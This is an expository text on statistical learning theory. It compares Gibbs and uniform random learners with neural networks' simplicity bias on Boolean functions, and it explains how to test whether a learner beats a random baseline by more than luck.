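Before the learner has seen any examples, a random draw almost always returns a useless rule. After 10 examples the most likely error is 0.2, and after 50 it is 0.05. The error falls because the examples change the set of rules available, while the method of drawing stays the same.

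Because the learner picks a surviving rule at random, its accuracy on the next random example equals the share of surviving rules that get that example right. In the invented class, about 53% of the rules survive the first example, and after 50 examples about 96% of those left survive the next one. For the uniform random learner with two possible labels, the share is one half at every new input.

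On a small domain the formula gives the learner credit for memorised labels, because $\varepsilon$ counts errors on all inputs. If we apply it to all $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits and draw 64 training strings with replacement, the mean error falls to about 0.32, although it is still 0.5 on unseen strings. (The exact figure is 0.30. The calculation divides one average over training sets by another, which gives too much weight to training sets with many repeats, because they leave more functions standing. Physicists call this shortcut the annealed approximation.)

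### Exhaustive learning

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. They took networks whose weights can have only two values, explored the whole ensemble for a simple Boolean task, and calculated the average accuracy of the networks that fit $m$ examples. They showed that the learning curve depends only on how accuracy is distributed over the ensemble before training. In the notation above, the average accuracy is

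$$G_m=\frac{\sum_\varepsilon \rho(\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+1}}{\sum_\varepsilon \rho(\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon)^{m}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a fraction of networks. Many weight settings can produce the same function, and each setting counts separately, so a random draw from such an ensemble need not be uniform over the functions its networks can compute.

In principle, this lets one predict how well a network will learn a task by drawing random networks, measuring their errors on the task and calculating the curve. But the curve soon depends on networks too rare to turn up in a sample. In the invented class, rules with an error of 0.05 or less make up more than 99% of the expected survivors after 50 examples, yet a random sample of 50 rules from the full class would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

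The low-error end of $\rho$ determines how the learning curve ends. If the best wrong rule has an error $\varepsilon_1$ above zero, the expected number of wrong rules that fit all $m$ examples falls exponentially, at least as fast as $(1-\varepsilon_1)^m$. Cohn and Tesauro mention an experiment from 1988 in which the average error did fall exponentially with the number of examples. With continuous weights there is usually no such gap. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. If it has $d$ continuous weights and the inputs have no preferred direction, the density of perceptrons with a small error $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{d-2}$. The product $\varepsilon^{d-2}(1-\varepsilon)^m$ then peaks at an error of about $d/m$ for large $m$, so doubling the data halves the typical error. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*,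 Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found this inverse relation for continuous weights whenever the training error varies smoothly with them.

These physicists also wanted to cover learners that get some training examples wrong. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a random process that ends in a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a network with training error $E$ is proportional to its prior times $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. If $E$ counts mistakes and $T=1$, a network with three mistakes is about 5% as likely as one with the same prior and no mistakes. As $T$ goes to zero, only the networks with the fewest training errors remain. If the class contains the target, these networks fit every example, and the procedure is the Gibbs learner described above. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025)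 still calls it zero-temperature Gibbs learning. Seung and colleagues also treated targets that no network in the class can compute, where there may be no perfect fit.

### The binary perceptron's jump

If each weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the error can fall abruptly. Suppose a perceptron with $N$ such weights labels random inputs, and the Gibbs learner draws at random from the perceptrons of the same kind that fit those labels. For large $N$, the learner keeps making errors until it has about 1.25 examples per weight, when its error drops straight to zero. Haussler and colleagues put the jump at 1.245, citing calculations with the replica method, a technique from physics that was not rigorous at the time. They also report that exhaustive computer enumerations for up to 32 weights agree with this. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier,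 Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249 and proves that the replica formulas behind such results are correct.

The survival formula explains why there is a jump at all. If the inputs have no preferred direction, a perceptron that differs from the target in $j$ of its $N$ weights has an error of

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(1-\frac{2j}{N}\right).$$

With 1,000 weights, changing one produces an error of 2%. Only 1,000 perceptrons are this close to the target, and the chance that any of them fits all 1,250 examples is about one in a hundred million. Far more perceptrons are further from the target, and it remains to work out how many examples are needed to rule them all out.

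Haussler and colleagues answer this by setting the number of perceptrons at each error level against the rate at which examples remove them. With $\alpha=m/N$ examples per weight, the logarithm of the expected number of survivors with error $\varepsilon$, divided by $N$, is approximately

$$s(\varepsilon)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $s(\varepsilon)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ and $p=\sin^2(\pi\varepsilon/2)$ is the share of weights that differ. Where this is positive, exponentially many wrong perceptrons survive on average. As $\alpha$ grows, the range of errors for which it is positive shrinks to a point near $\varepsilon=0.26$ and vanishes at $\alpha=1.448$. Beyond that point, the target is almost certainly the only perceptron left, and any learner that fits the data must return it.

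In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), Baum and Lyuu had already proved that only the target perceptron fits the data, but their proof required 2.0821 examples per weight. Lyuu and Rivin lowered this to 1.44797 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. They also showed that below this threshold, the expected number of wrong perceptrons that fit the data grows exponentially with the number of weights.

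The apparent conflict with a jump at 1.25 arises because an expected number can be large even when the typical number is zero. If one training set in a million leaves a billion wrong perceptrons and all the others leave none, the average is still a thousand. Between about 1.25 and 1.448 examples per weight, rare, unlucky training sets dominate the average in the same way. The replica method handles this effect correctly, unlike the annealed approximation.

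Finding the one remaining perceptron is a separate problem, because searching all $2^N$ candidates is infeasible for large $N$. Generalised approximate message passing, the efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analyse, needs about 1.493 examples per weight to find it. The Gibbs learner in this theory serves only to calculate what the data determine.

### A guarantee for every rule that fits

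The average over survivors says little about the worst of them. In the invented class, about nine of the coin-flipping rules are still there after 10 examples. A standard bound covers every fitting rule at once. If the class $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, the expected number of surviving rules with an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\mathcal{F}|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $|\mathcal{F}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

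$$\varepsilon\leq\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training examples, every rule in the class that fits them has an error no larger than this. For $2^{20}$ rules, 500 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.034. For all $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits and 64 examples, it is 1.43, so it is as useless as the earlier bound for this class.

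Like the earlier guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, this bound holds for any target. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it applies only to rules that fit the data, and a small class usually contains none. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of the $2^{20}$ rules fits 500 different inputs would be at most $2^{-480}$. Finding a fitting rule in a small class is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not coin tosses. Finding one in the class of all functions is no evidence, because that class always contains one. Mingard and colleagues later restricted a random learner on Boolean functions by complexity, which is one way of choosing a small class.

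However, the size of the class is a crude measure. For the invented class with 50 examples, the bound is 0.24, while the mean error of the survivors is 0.04. Haussler and colleagues give a more extreme case with conjunctions, rules that answer 1 if every bit on some list is 1. With 1,000 bits there are about $2^{1000}$ conjunctions. Suppose the target always answers 1. Every wrong conjunction then errs on at least half of the inputs, and a calculation based on class size gives about 1,000 random examples to exclude them all with 95% confidence. But each example rules out every conjunction that lists a bit that is 0 in that example, and this eliminates about half of the remaining bits each time. After 15 examples, the probability that any of the 1,000 bits is left is only about 3%.

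With the same class but a target that always answers 0, their bound on the error falls only slowly, roughly as log(m)/m for m examples. This is because some long conjunctions also answer 0 almost always, so examples rarely rule them out. Unlike the uniform random learner's error, a Gibbs learner's error generally depends on the target, because it depends on which other rules in the class are close to the target.

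### Typical and worst-case fitting rules

Large models often have so many rules that fit the training data that a guarantee for all of them is unattainable. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, therefore measured the whole distribution of test errors among these rules. They started with linear classifiers (perceptrons with continuous weights) and drew weight vectors uniformly from all directions that classify the training set without error. Drawing directions at random and rejecting those that don't fit would have taken far too long, so they used a sampling method that moves only among directions that fit.

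Nearly all of the 10,000 sampled classifiers had a test error of 5% or less at telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 350 training images of 784 pixels each. On the harder task of telling shirts from trousers, about 60% had an error of 5% or less, and nearly all had an error of 8% or less. The researchers then looked for bad classifiers by adding up to 433 artificial training points, built from the negatives of the training images. Any classifier that fits the enlarged set also fits the 350 real images, but the ones they found this way got almost every test image wrong.

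On the same task and training data, the worst classifier that fits the data is wrong nearly all the time, while the typical one is hardly ever wrong. No bound that covers every fitting classifier could have predicted the typical one's low error. The error is low because the draw is uniform over weight directions, and two similar images fall on the same side of most classifiers drawn this way. The size of the class doesn't explain it, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels when there are fewer images than pixels.

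Theisen and colleagues also noticed that, among classifiers that fit the training data, error varies less as models grow, both on artificial data and in networks with a fixed random first layer. They conjectured that the error of nearly every such classifier approaches one typical value, and proved this for a simplified case in which any two examples, each multiplied by its label, have the same positive correlation.

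In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved that when there are few enough training examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small fraction of the linear classifiers that fit them have nearly the same error. The proof covers two standard models of random data. But they dispute that this error is generally low. They trace the earlier theoretical claim to the equal-correlation assumption, which in their setting can hold only if the distance between the two classes grows with the number of dimensions. At a fixed distance, the typical fitting classifier did clearly worse than one found by gradient descent, the standard training method, at every ratio of examples to dimensions that they tried.

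In one of their models, each class is a cloud of points with unit spread in every direction, and the centres of the clouds are two units apart. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, their equations give the typical linear classifier that fits them an error of about 47%. Averaging the examples, after reversing the sign of those in one class, gives a linear classifier with an error of about 38%, and no linear classifier can do better than 16%. Choosing at random within the linear class therefore improves on the uniform random learner by only three percentage points, while averaging improves on it by about twelve.

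The two papers disagree partly because they define "good" differently. Theisen and colleagues compare the typical classifier with the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui compare it with what efficient algorithms find. The real images are also much easier to separate than the clouds, and in Chen and El Alaoui's theory the typical classifier does become good as the classes move apart or the number of examples grows.

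The comparison shows a flaw in one argument by Theisen and colleagues. They chose uniform weight directions so that their results would not depend on the training algorithm. They expected other reasonable distributions to give similar results, since these also assign zero probability to any set of directions with zero area. But in 3,000 dimensions, a set can have a positive area and still be an exponentially small part of the whole. Gradient descent ended up in such a set, so for linear classifiers with few examples, the typical fitting rule is a poor guide to the trained one. It is harder to say whether the same holds for deep networks. Theisen and colleagues found their sampling method impractical even for linearised deep networks, and bounds for networks with random weights came only from 2024 on.

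## Neural networks against the random learner on Boolean functions, 2017 to 2025

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary training of a large neural network can easily find a function that only memorises the training data. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and trained standard image networks on them, using the same settings as for the real labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also fitted the training set but had a low error on new photographs.

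When the researchers randomised only part of the labels, the networks again fitted every training set perfectly, and the error on new images rose with the share of random labels, approaching the random learner's expected error of 90% with ten classes. Random training labels carry no information that any learner could use, so this figure alone is no evidence about the networks' bias. The experiment is informative because it shows that the same network and training procedure can return a function that generalises or one that doesn't, depending on the labels.

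That rules out the easiest explanation of the low error on real labels, which is that the class contains only a few functions. If it did, the guarantee for small classes would apply, and fitting the data would be enough. But these networks had between 24 and 179 weights per training image, and they could evidently memorise. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the result by regularisation either. Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising, and the paper reported that they can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The statistician Leo Breiman had asked in 1995 why neural networks with so many weights don't overfit, and the 2017 paper illustrated the puzzle vividly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from it.

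### A network and the random learner on the same targets

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a network with the random learner on the seven-bit system. Their network has seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output bit. They checked that it can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so its function class is practically the same as the random learner's.

They plotted the error against the complexity of the target. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so they used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression. A function of seven bits becomes a string of 128 labels once we put the inputs in numerical order. The algorithm reads this string from left to right and cuts it into words, where each word is the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. The string 010101… has only three words, since everything after the first 0 and the first 1 repeats what came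 before. If $N_w$ is the number of words, the complexity of a string of length $n$ is

$$K=\log_2 n\cdot\frac{N_w(\text{forwards})+N_w(\text{backwards})}{2}.$$

For $n=128$ the factor $\log_2 n$ is 7, so the alternating string has a complexity of 21. The two constant strings have a complexity of 7 by definition. The measure is better for ranking functions than for estimating their length in bits. In 100 million uniform draws, the highest value was about 179, although 128 bits can encode any of these strings.

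Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network from 500 random starting points, with a different training set each time. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on small batches of examples, often failed to fit these training sets. They therefore used a variant that more often picks examples on which the network has recently done badly. The network's error was well below the random learner's on simple targets and rose as the targets became more complex.

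They also trained the network on truly random targets, where its error was equal to the baseline or higher. Wolpert's theorem requires the error to average exactly 0.5 over all targets, but it can be higher on a particular target. If a target gives the label 1 to exactly 64 of the 128 strings, and 35 of those are in the training half, only 29 are left for the test half, so a learner that favours the more common training label will tend to be wrong on the test half. A learner that always predicts the more common training label has an expected error of about 53.5% on a target with 64 ones.

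This raises the suspicion that the network's advantage on simple targets is also just a preference for the more common label, since a string with few ones tends to have a low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this with targets that have equally many zeros and ones. The error still varied a lot and rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity, so class balance can't be the whole explanation. (In this check they drew the 64 training strings with replacement and measured the error on all 128 strings. The random learner's error on that measure is about 30%, so 0.5 would be the wrong line to compare with.)

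Valle Pérez and colleagues generated the targets in the main comparison by drawing random weights for the same network. This is a weakness, because even the most complex targets were functions that the network tends to compute. The network generalised on some targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity, and they infer that its bias follows a better notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv does. But the same result would occur if the network were well suited to targets from its own distribution, whether or not those targets are simple.

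### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested which functions the network produces most often before training by drawing its weights at random up to ten billion times and counting how often each function came up. The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$. For the uniform random learner, $P(f)$ is $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$, for every function.

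The network's prior is nothing like that. If we rank the functions from most to least common, the probability of the one at rank $r$ is close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{128\,\ln 2\;\cdot r}.$$

The most common function thus has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common half of that, the third a third, and so on. The formula has no adjustable constants and fits the sampled part of the curve. If it also holds for the rest, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Different ways of drawing the weights barely changed the curve.

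The common functions were all simple ones. The researchers had expected this from an upper bound in algorithmic information theory, which applies to many procedures that turn random inputs into outputs:

$$P(f)\leq 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the procedure but not on $f$. The bound doesn't prove that networks have a simplicity bias, because a uniform prior also satisfies it with suitable constants. But if some functions are much more likely than others, the bound implies that the likely ones must be simple. It also allows simple functions to be rare, which turned out to matter.

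The same idea applies to larger networks through a guarantee. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training labels. If we draw networks at random until one fits, its expected error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\leq\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set. For the uniform random learner with two classes, $P(U)=2^{-m}$, and with a large training set the bound on $\varepsilon$ comes out at almost exactly 0.5. A prior that gives the training labels a higher probability yields a lower bound.

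Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits grouped into two classes. The error was 2.3% and the bound was 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a $P(U)$ of roughly $10^{-620}$, compared with about $10^{-3010}$ under the uniform prior. On CIFAR-10, also with two classes, the network had an error of 32% and a bound of 48.5%, which is barely better than guessing. When the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, $P(U)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the error. So the network can express functions that memorise, but they have far less weight than those that generalise.

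The guarantee is for networks drawn at random. Applying it to trained networks assumes that gradient descent finds the functions that fit the training data in roughly the same proportions as random drawing does.

### Weakening the bias

None of this shows that simplicity bias causes the good generalisation, because some other property of the network could be responsible. Testing this requires changing the bias, but nobody could change it much in the usual networks. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. The 2018 network used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With tanh, which squashes values to between −1 and 1, the simplicity bias depends strongly on the weight scale $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random starting weights.

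Their networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units each. At a weight scale of 1, the prior over functions is very close to that of a ReLU network. At a scale of 8, it is still biased towards simple functions, but less so.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describes the procedure in more detail. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) picked one target function for each level of complexity. They trained each network 1,000 times, each time starting from new random weights and using a new random set of 64 strings, and stopped each run as soon as the network made no training errors. They then tested it on the other 64 strings.

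On simple targets, the network with weight scale 1 had a much lower error than the one with scale 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The random learner's error was necessarily 0.5 throughout. At scale 1, the function learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while at scale 8 the networks typically learned a function more complex than the target.

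Both networks have the same layers and fit the same training data, so this is much better evidence for simplicity bias than the 2018 comparison. It isn't conclusive, though, because a larger weight scale also means the network starts training from a complex function, and it may change how gradient descent moves from there.

The targets are again a problem, because Mingard and colleagues generated them by shuffling strings with a chosen number of ones. They note that this favours simple targets with very unequal numbers of zeros and ones. On those targets, a learner that preferred the more common label would beat the random learner by a wide margin. They therefore ran further experiments on balanced targets, built by repeating a short pattern, such as 10011010, to fill the whole string. The network with weight scale 1 generalised well on these too.

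Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on images. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and the error on new images rose with the weight scale and the number of layers. When they randomised a quarter or a half of the digit labels, the more strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. They couldn't calculate the prior in the same detail for images, so they argue from the resemblance to the Boolean results.

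### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Mingard and colleagues estimate that, at weight scale 8, the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The network still generalises badly because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

Suppose we measure complexity on an ideal scale, where $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$ and $K$ runs from 0 to 127. Half of all functions then have the highest complexity, and a uniform draw almost never returns a simple one. The probability that random weights produce some function of complexity $K$ is

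$$P(K)\approx 2^K\cdot P(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is the typical probability of one such function. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found that $P(K)$ is indeed nearly flat at weight scale 1. If $P(f)$ falls more slowly, say as $2^{-0.65K}$, then $P(K)$ grows as $2^{0.35K}$, and random weights nearly always produce something complex. This is what they found at weight scale 8.

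The factor of $10^{25}$ is about $2^{83}$. Since the average function has a probability of $2^{-128}$, each of the simplest ones has a probability of about $2^{-45}$, or one in 35 trillion. For the strongly biased network, that probability is around 1%.

A rough calculation shows how this affects learning from 64 examples. Averaged over all labellings of the 64 training strings, the functions that fit the labels hold $2^{-64}$ of any prior. We take this as the weight of the functions that fit by luck and compare it with the weight of the target. With a flat $P(K)$, each of the 128 complexity levels gets $1/128$ of the total, so a target of complexity $K$ has probability $2^{-K-7}$. For the weaker bias we use $2^{-45-0.65K}$, which runs from $2^{-45}$ for the simplest functions to about $2^{-128}$ for the most complex. The table gives the odds of the target against the functions that fit by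 luck.

| Complexity of the target | Flat $P(K)$ | Weaker bias | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2^{37}$ | $2^{6}$ | $2^{-64}$ |
| 40 | $2^{17}$ | $2^{-7}$ | $2^{-64}$ |
| 60 | $2^{-3}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-64}$ |
| 80 | $2^{-23}$ | $2^{-33}$ | $2^{-64}$ |

With the strong bias, the target outweighs the lucky functions up to a complexity of about 57, and with the weaker bias only up to about 29. Beyond these points, a random network that fits the data most likely fits by accident, and it will err on about half of the unseen strings. The real transition is more gradual, because the calculation ignores functions that differ from the target on just a few strings, which often fit the data and also have a low error. The complexities are also not Lempel-Ziv values. Still, the calculation explains why the advantage over the random learner shrinks as targets become more complex. The prior gives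 a complex target so little weight that 64 examples can't make up for it.

Losses on complex targets must balance the network's gains on simple ones, but these losses are hard to see in an experiment. Simple targets are so rare that an error only slightly above 0.5 on complex targets is enough to offset the gains.

### Predicting which functions training finds

If this account is right, we should be able to predict the results of training from the prior $P(f)$ and the data alone, by treating the trained network as a Gibbs learner with that prior.

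By the survival formula from the previous section, the average weight of a function with error $\varepsilon$ after $m$ examples is then roughly proportional to $P(f)(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are far too many functions to calculate this for each, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

$$P(K\mid S)\ \propto\ P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\varepsilon)^m\big\rangle_5.$$

Here $S$ is the training set, and the brackets stand for the average over the five functions of complexity $K$ that are closest to the target. The first factor, $P(K)$, comes from drawing random weights and does not depend on the target or the training data. The second factor depends on the target and the size of the training set but not on the network.

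They compared the prediction with the functions that 1,000 training runs found, for several targets and training set sizes. The predicted distribution of complexities was close to the measured one in most cases. The same second factor, multiplied by a different prior for each weight scale, gave roughly the right distribution for both. Using only the closest function at each complexity, or the closest 50, made little difference.

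This is impressive given how crude the formula is. It treats all functions of a given complexity as if they were as close to the target as the best five, which is false for nearly all of them. The researchers justify this step by its success and don't derive it. The survival term is also only approximate on such a small domain. A function with one wrong label matches the target on a random half of the strings with probability 0.5, but the formula gives $(1-1/128)^{64}$, or about 0.61. With five wrong labels, the correct value is about 0.03 and the formula gives 0.08. The formula uses the same approximation for both networks, so the approximation can't explain the difference between them.

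The formula predicts the complexity of the learned function, not its error on unseen strings. The two are related, but a function can be as complex as the target and still be wrong on half the test set.

### A random learner with a complexity limit

Mingard and colleagues gave the random learner a simplicity bias by allowing only functions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity of at most $K_M$ and choosing uniformly among those that fit the training data. This is a Gibbs learner with a uniform prior over a restricted class. It uses no network or gradient descent, so it shows what a preference for simple functions can achieve on its own.

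The training set contained 100 of the 128 strings. The other 28 labels are free, so $2^{28}$ functions, about 268 million, fit the training data. A computer can go through them one by one and calculate the learner's expected error exactly for every limit.

If the limit is below the target's complexity, usually no permitted function fits the training data. The error on unseen strings is lowest when the limit equals the target's complexity. Above that, the error rises roughly linearly, because each increase allows more wrong functions that fit the training data. With no limit, the learner is the uniform random learner again, and its mean error is exactly 0.5.

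The bound for finite classes from the previous section also grows linearly with the complexity limit. If about $2^{K_M}$ functions satisfy the limit, each additional bit raises the bound by $\ln 2/100$, or about 0.7 percentage points.

The researchers applied the same limit to neural networks by training thousands of them and discarding every result that was too complex. For the network with weight scale 1, how far the limit was above the target's complexity hardly mattered. In 10,000 runs it never returned a function with a complexity much above 70, so there was nothing to discard. At weight scale 8, none of the 10,000 results had a complexity much below 70. The strongly biased network, with weight scale 1, thus behaves as if it had a complexity limit, although it can compute nearly every function and has no information about the target's complexity. The random learner does well only if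 its limit is set close to the right value.

Experiments with five-bit strings show the limits of describing networks as preferring "simple" functions. There are $2^{32}$ functions of five bits, about 4.3 billion, so Mingard and colleagues could check all of them. They trained on 16 of the 32 strings. One target was the pattern 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth bit. The network with weight scale 1 learned this target well, and so did the random learner with a suitable limit.

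Another target was 1001 repeated eight times, where the label is 1 if the last two bits are equal. It has the same Lempel-Ziv complexity as the first. Yet it didn't come up once in 100 million draws of random weights, and the trained network did not generalise well on it. On parity, which depends on all five bits, the network did worse than the uniform random learner. Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't capture the network's bias against such functions. (With seven bits and 100 training strings, the network did learn both the equal-bits rule and parity, perhaps because the training set covered most of the domain.)

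### When a random network becomes the random learner

The bias disappears completely in the limit of a very deep tanh network with large weights. In such a network, a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer, which physicists call the chaotic regime. After enough layers, two similar inputs produce outputs no more alike than two very different inputs do.

Mingard and colleagues use this to prove that the prior over functions becomes uniform. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs, before they are turned into labels, follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. We therefore only need to know how the outputs for different inputs are correlated. In the chaotic regime, as the number of layers goes to infinity, the covariance of the outputs for inputs $x$ and $x'$ approaches

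$$\mathbb{E}\big[z(x)\,z(x')\big]\to\begin{cases}q & \text{if } x=x'\\ q\,c & \text{if } x\neq x',\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is a positive constant and the correlation $c$ is the same for every pair of inputs. As the weight scale also goes to infinity, $c$ goes to zero.

Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent. Each output is positive or negative with probability one half, regardless of the others, so each function on the seven-bit system has a probability of exactly $2^{-128}$. Drawing weights at random until the network fits the training data would therefore return each fitting function with equal probability, as the uniform random learner does.

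The proof requires width, depth and weight scale all to go to infinity. A network with ten layers, 40 units per layer and a weight scale of 8 is still far from that limit, as its factor of $10^{25}$ shows. With small weights, the correlation instead goes to 1 as depth increases, and random weights produce only constant functions. ReLU networks do not have a chaotic regime of this kind, and changing their weight scale hardly affects the prior.

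The limit matters because it shows that a network's size alone doesn't give it a bias toward simple functions. Adding layers and units doesn't make a network less able to fit the data, but it can remove the bias entirely if the weights are large. Mingard and colleagues don't establish how quickly the bias fades as a network approaches the limit, so the proof can't yet be used to predict the error of a given finite network.

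## How to test whether a learner beats the baseline by more than luck

A learner can have a low error on one task because of luck or a suitable bias. To tell these apart, we can compare it with the uniform random learner in five steps.

1. Choose the tasks, and write down where they come from, before training anything.
2. For each task, hold out some inputs and make sure that none of them is also in the training set.
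3. Train the learner and check that it fits every training label.
4. Count its errors on the held-out inputs and calculate how often the random learner would do at least as well.
5. Repeat on fresh tasks from the same source.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner beats the baseline on average over all functions, so a test result always applies to some narrower source of tasks, such as photographs labelled by people or Boolean functions of low complexity.

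### One test, worked

Suppose a network trains on 64 of the seven-bit strings and makes 16 errors on the other 64. That is four standard deviations below the random learner's average of 32. By the binomial formula, the probability that the random learner does as well is

$$P(\text{errors}\leq 16)=\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{16}\binom{64}{k}\approx 3.9\times10^{-5}.$$

Such small probabilities are easier to compare as bits of surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. This result has 14.7 bits, so it is about as surprising as 14 or 15 heads in a row from a fair coin. If we would also have counted 48 errors as a sign of bias, we have to double the probability, which lowers the surprise by one bit.

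Bits of surprise measure how strong the evidence is that a learner beats the baseline, not by how much. The same 25% error rate gives 4.7 bits on 16 unseen inputs, 14.7 on 64 and about 52 on 256. With 10,000 unseen inputs, even an error rate of 48% is four standard deviations below chance, although a learner with that error rate is of little use.

The same quantity appears in research on how much inductive bias a task requires. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a broad space of hypotheses and define the required bias as

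$$I=-\log_2 P\big(\text{error on new inputs}\leq\varepsilon\ \big|\ \text{the hypothesis fits the training data}\big).$$

If the hypothesis space contains all functions with equal probability, this is the calculation we have just done. An error of 25% on 64 unseen strings requires 14.7 bits, and a perfect score requires 64, one for each string. But the random learner's error distribution is the same for every target, so learning a constant rule requires exactly as many bits as learning a list of coin tosses to the same error. The measure can show that one task is harder than another of the same size only if the hypothesis space makes some functions more probable than others.

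*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) shows this dependence by estimating the bits required for the same tasks in two spaces. One contains functions drawn with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby inputs similar outputs. The other contains large neural networks trained from different random starting points.

| Task | Bits required, kernel functions | Bits required, trained networks |
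|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Characters learned from one example each (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The networks need far fewer bits on the first three tasks, because training a network already supplies much of the bias these tasks require. However, these figures are extrapolations. A requirement of 327 bits means that about one network in $10^{98}$ is good enough, and no sample will ever contain one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fitted a chi-squared distribution to the test errors of the networks they sampled and calculated the probability from its far tail. If the true tail has a different shape, the estimate could be badly wrong.

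They also put the published error rates of existing models into the formula to estimate how much bias each model provides beyond that of the sampled networks. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier provides 0 bits, meaning that the sampled networks do better, while DenseNet, an image network, provides 7.2. AlexNet, another image network, also gets 0, which is surprising because its design suits photographs well. Perhaps converting the published error rates to the squared errors used for the samples distorted this estimate.

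### Luck that repeats

A single task isn't enough to show that a learner beats the baseline by more than luck, however many bits it yields. A learner could fit the training data by copying its labels, then label the unseen strings from a fixed list made by tossing a coin once for each of the 128 strings. On most targets it would get about half of the unseen strings wrong, but on one target it might happen to make only 16 errors.

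Running this learner again with 1,000 different random seeds gives 16 errors every time. The evidence is still 14.7 bits, because every run depends on the same chance event, the match between the list and the target. Pooling the runs would give 16,000 errors in 64,000 predictions, which is 126 standard deviations below chance, but only by wrongly treating the runs as independent.

A new random split of the same task reveals only part of the luck. About half of the new test strings come from the old test set, where the list is wrong 25% of the time, and the rest come from the old training set, where we expect it to be wrong 50% of the time. The list therefore makes 24 errors on average, which is still two standard deviations below chance. On a new, unrelated target, it averages 32 errors, which is chance level.

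Neural networks vary between seeds, but runs of the same design share much of what makes them succeed or fail on a given target. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, limits its conclusions from repeated seeds to further training runs of the same design. Similarly, the 1,000 runs per target by Mingard and colleagues give a precise average error for each target, but how far the result extends to other targets depends on how many targets they tried and how they chose them.

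The same distinction applies to the test problems. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), which compares ways of choosing among a language model's answers, separates how much the results of random choice vary on a fixed set of problems from whether an advantage carries over to new problems. The binomial formula covers only the first, so the researchers resample whole problems for the second.

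It is therefore safest to treat each task as one observation. The random learner makes fewer than 32 errors on 64 strings with probability 0.45, so it does this on ten tasks in a row about once in 2,900 attempts. Ten modest successes can thus be good evidence together even if none is impressive alone. The tasks must differ substantially, however, since ten targets that differ on only a few strings provide hardly more evidence than ten seeds on one task.

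If the coin-toss list kept doing well on fresh tasks, we would have to stop calling it luck. Perhaps the list contains unusually many zeros and the source mostly produces targets with many zeros. The learner would then have a bias that suits the source, even though nobody designed it.

### Choosing the best of several learners

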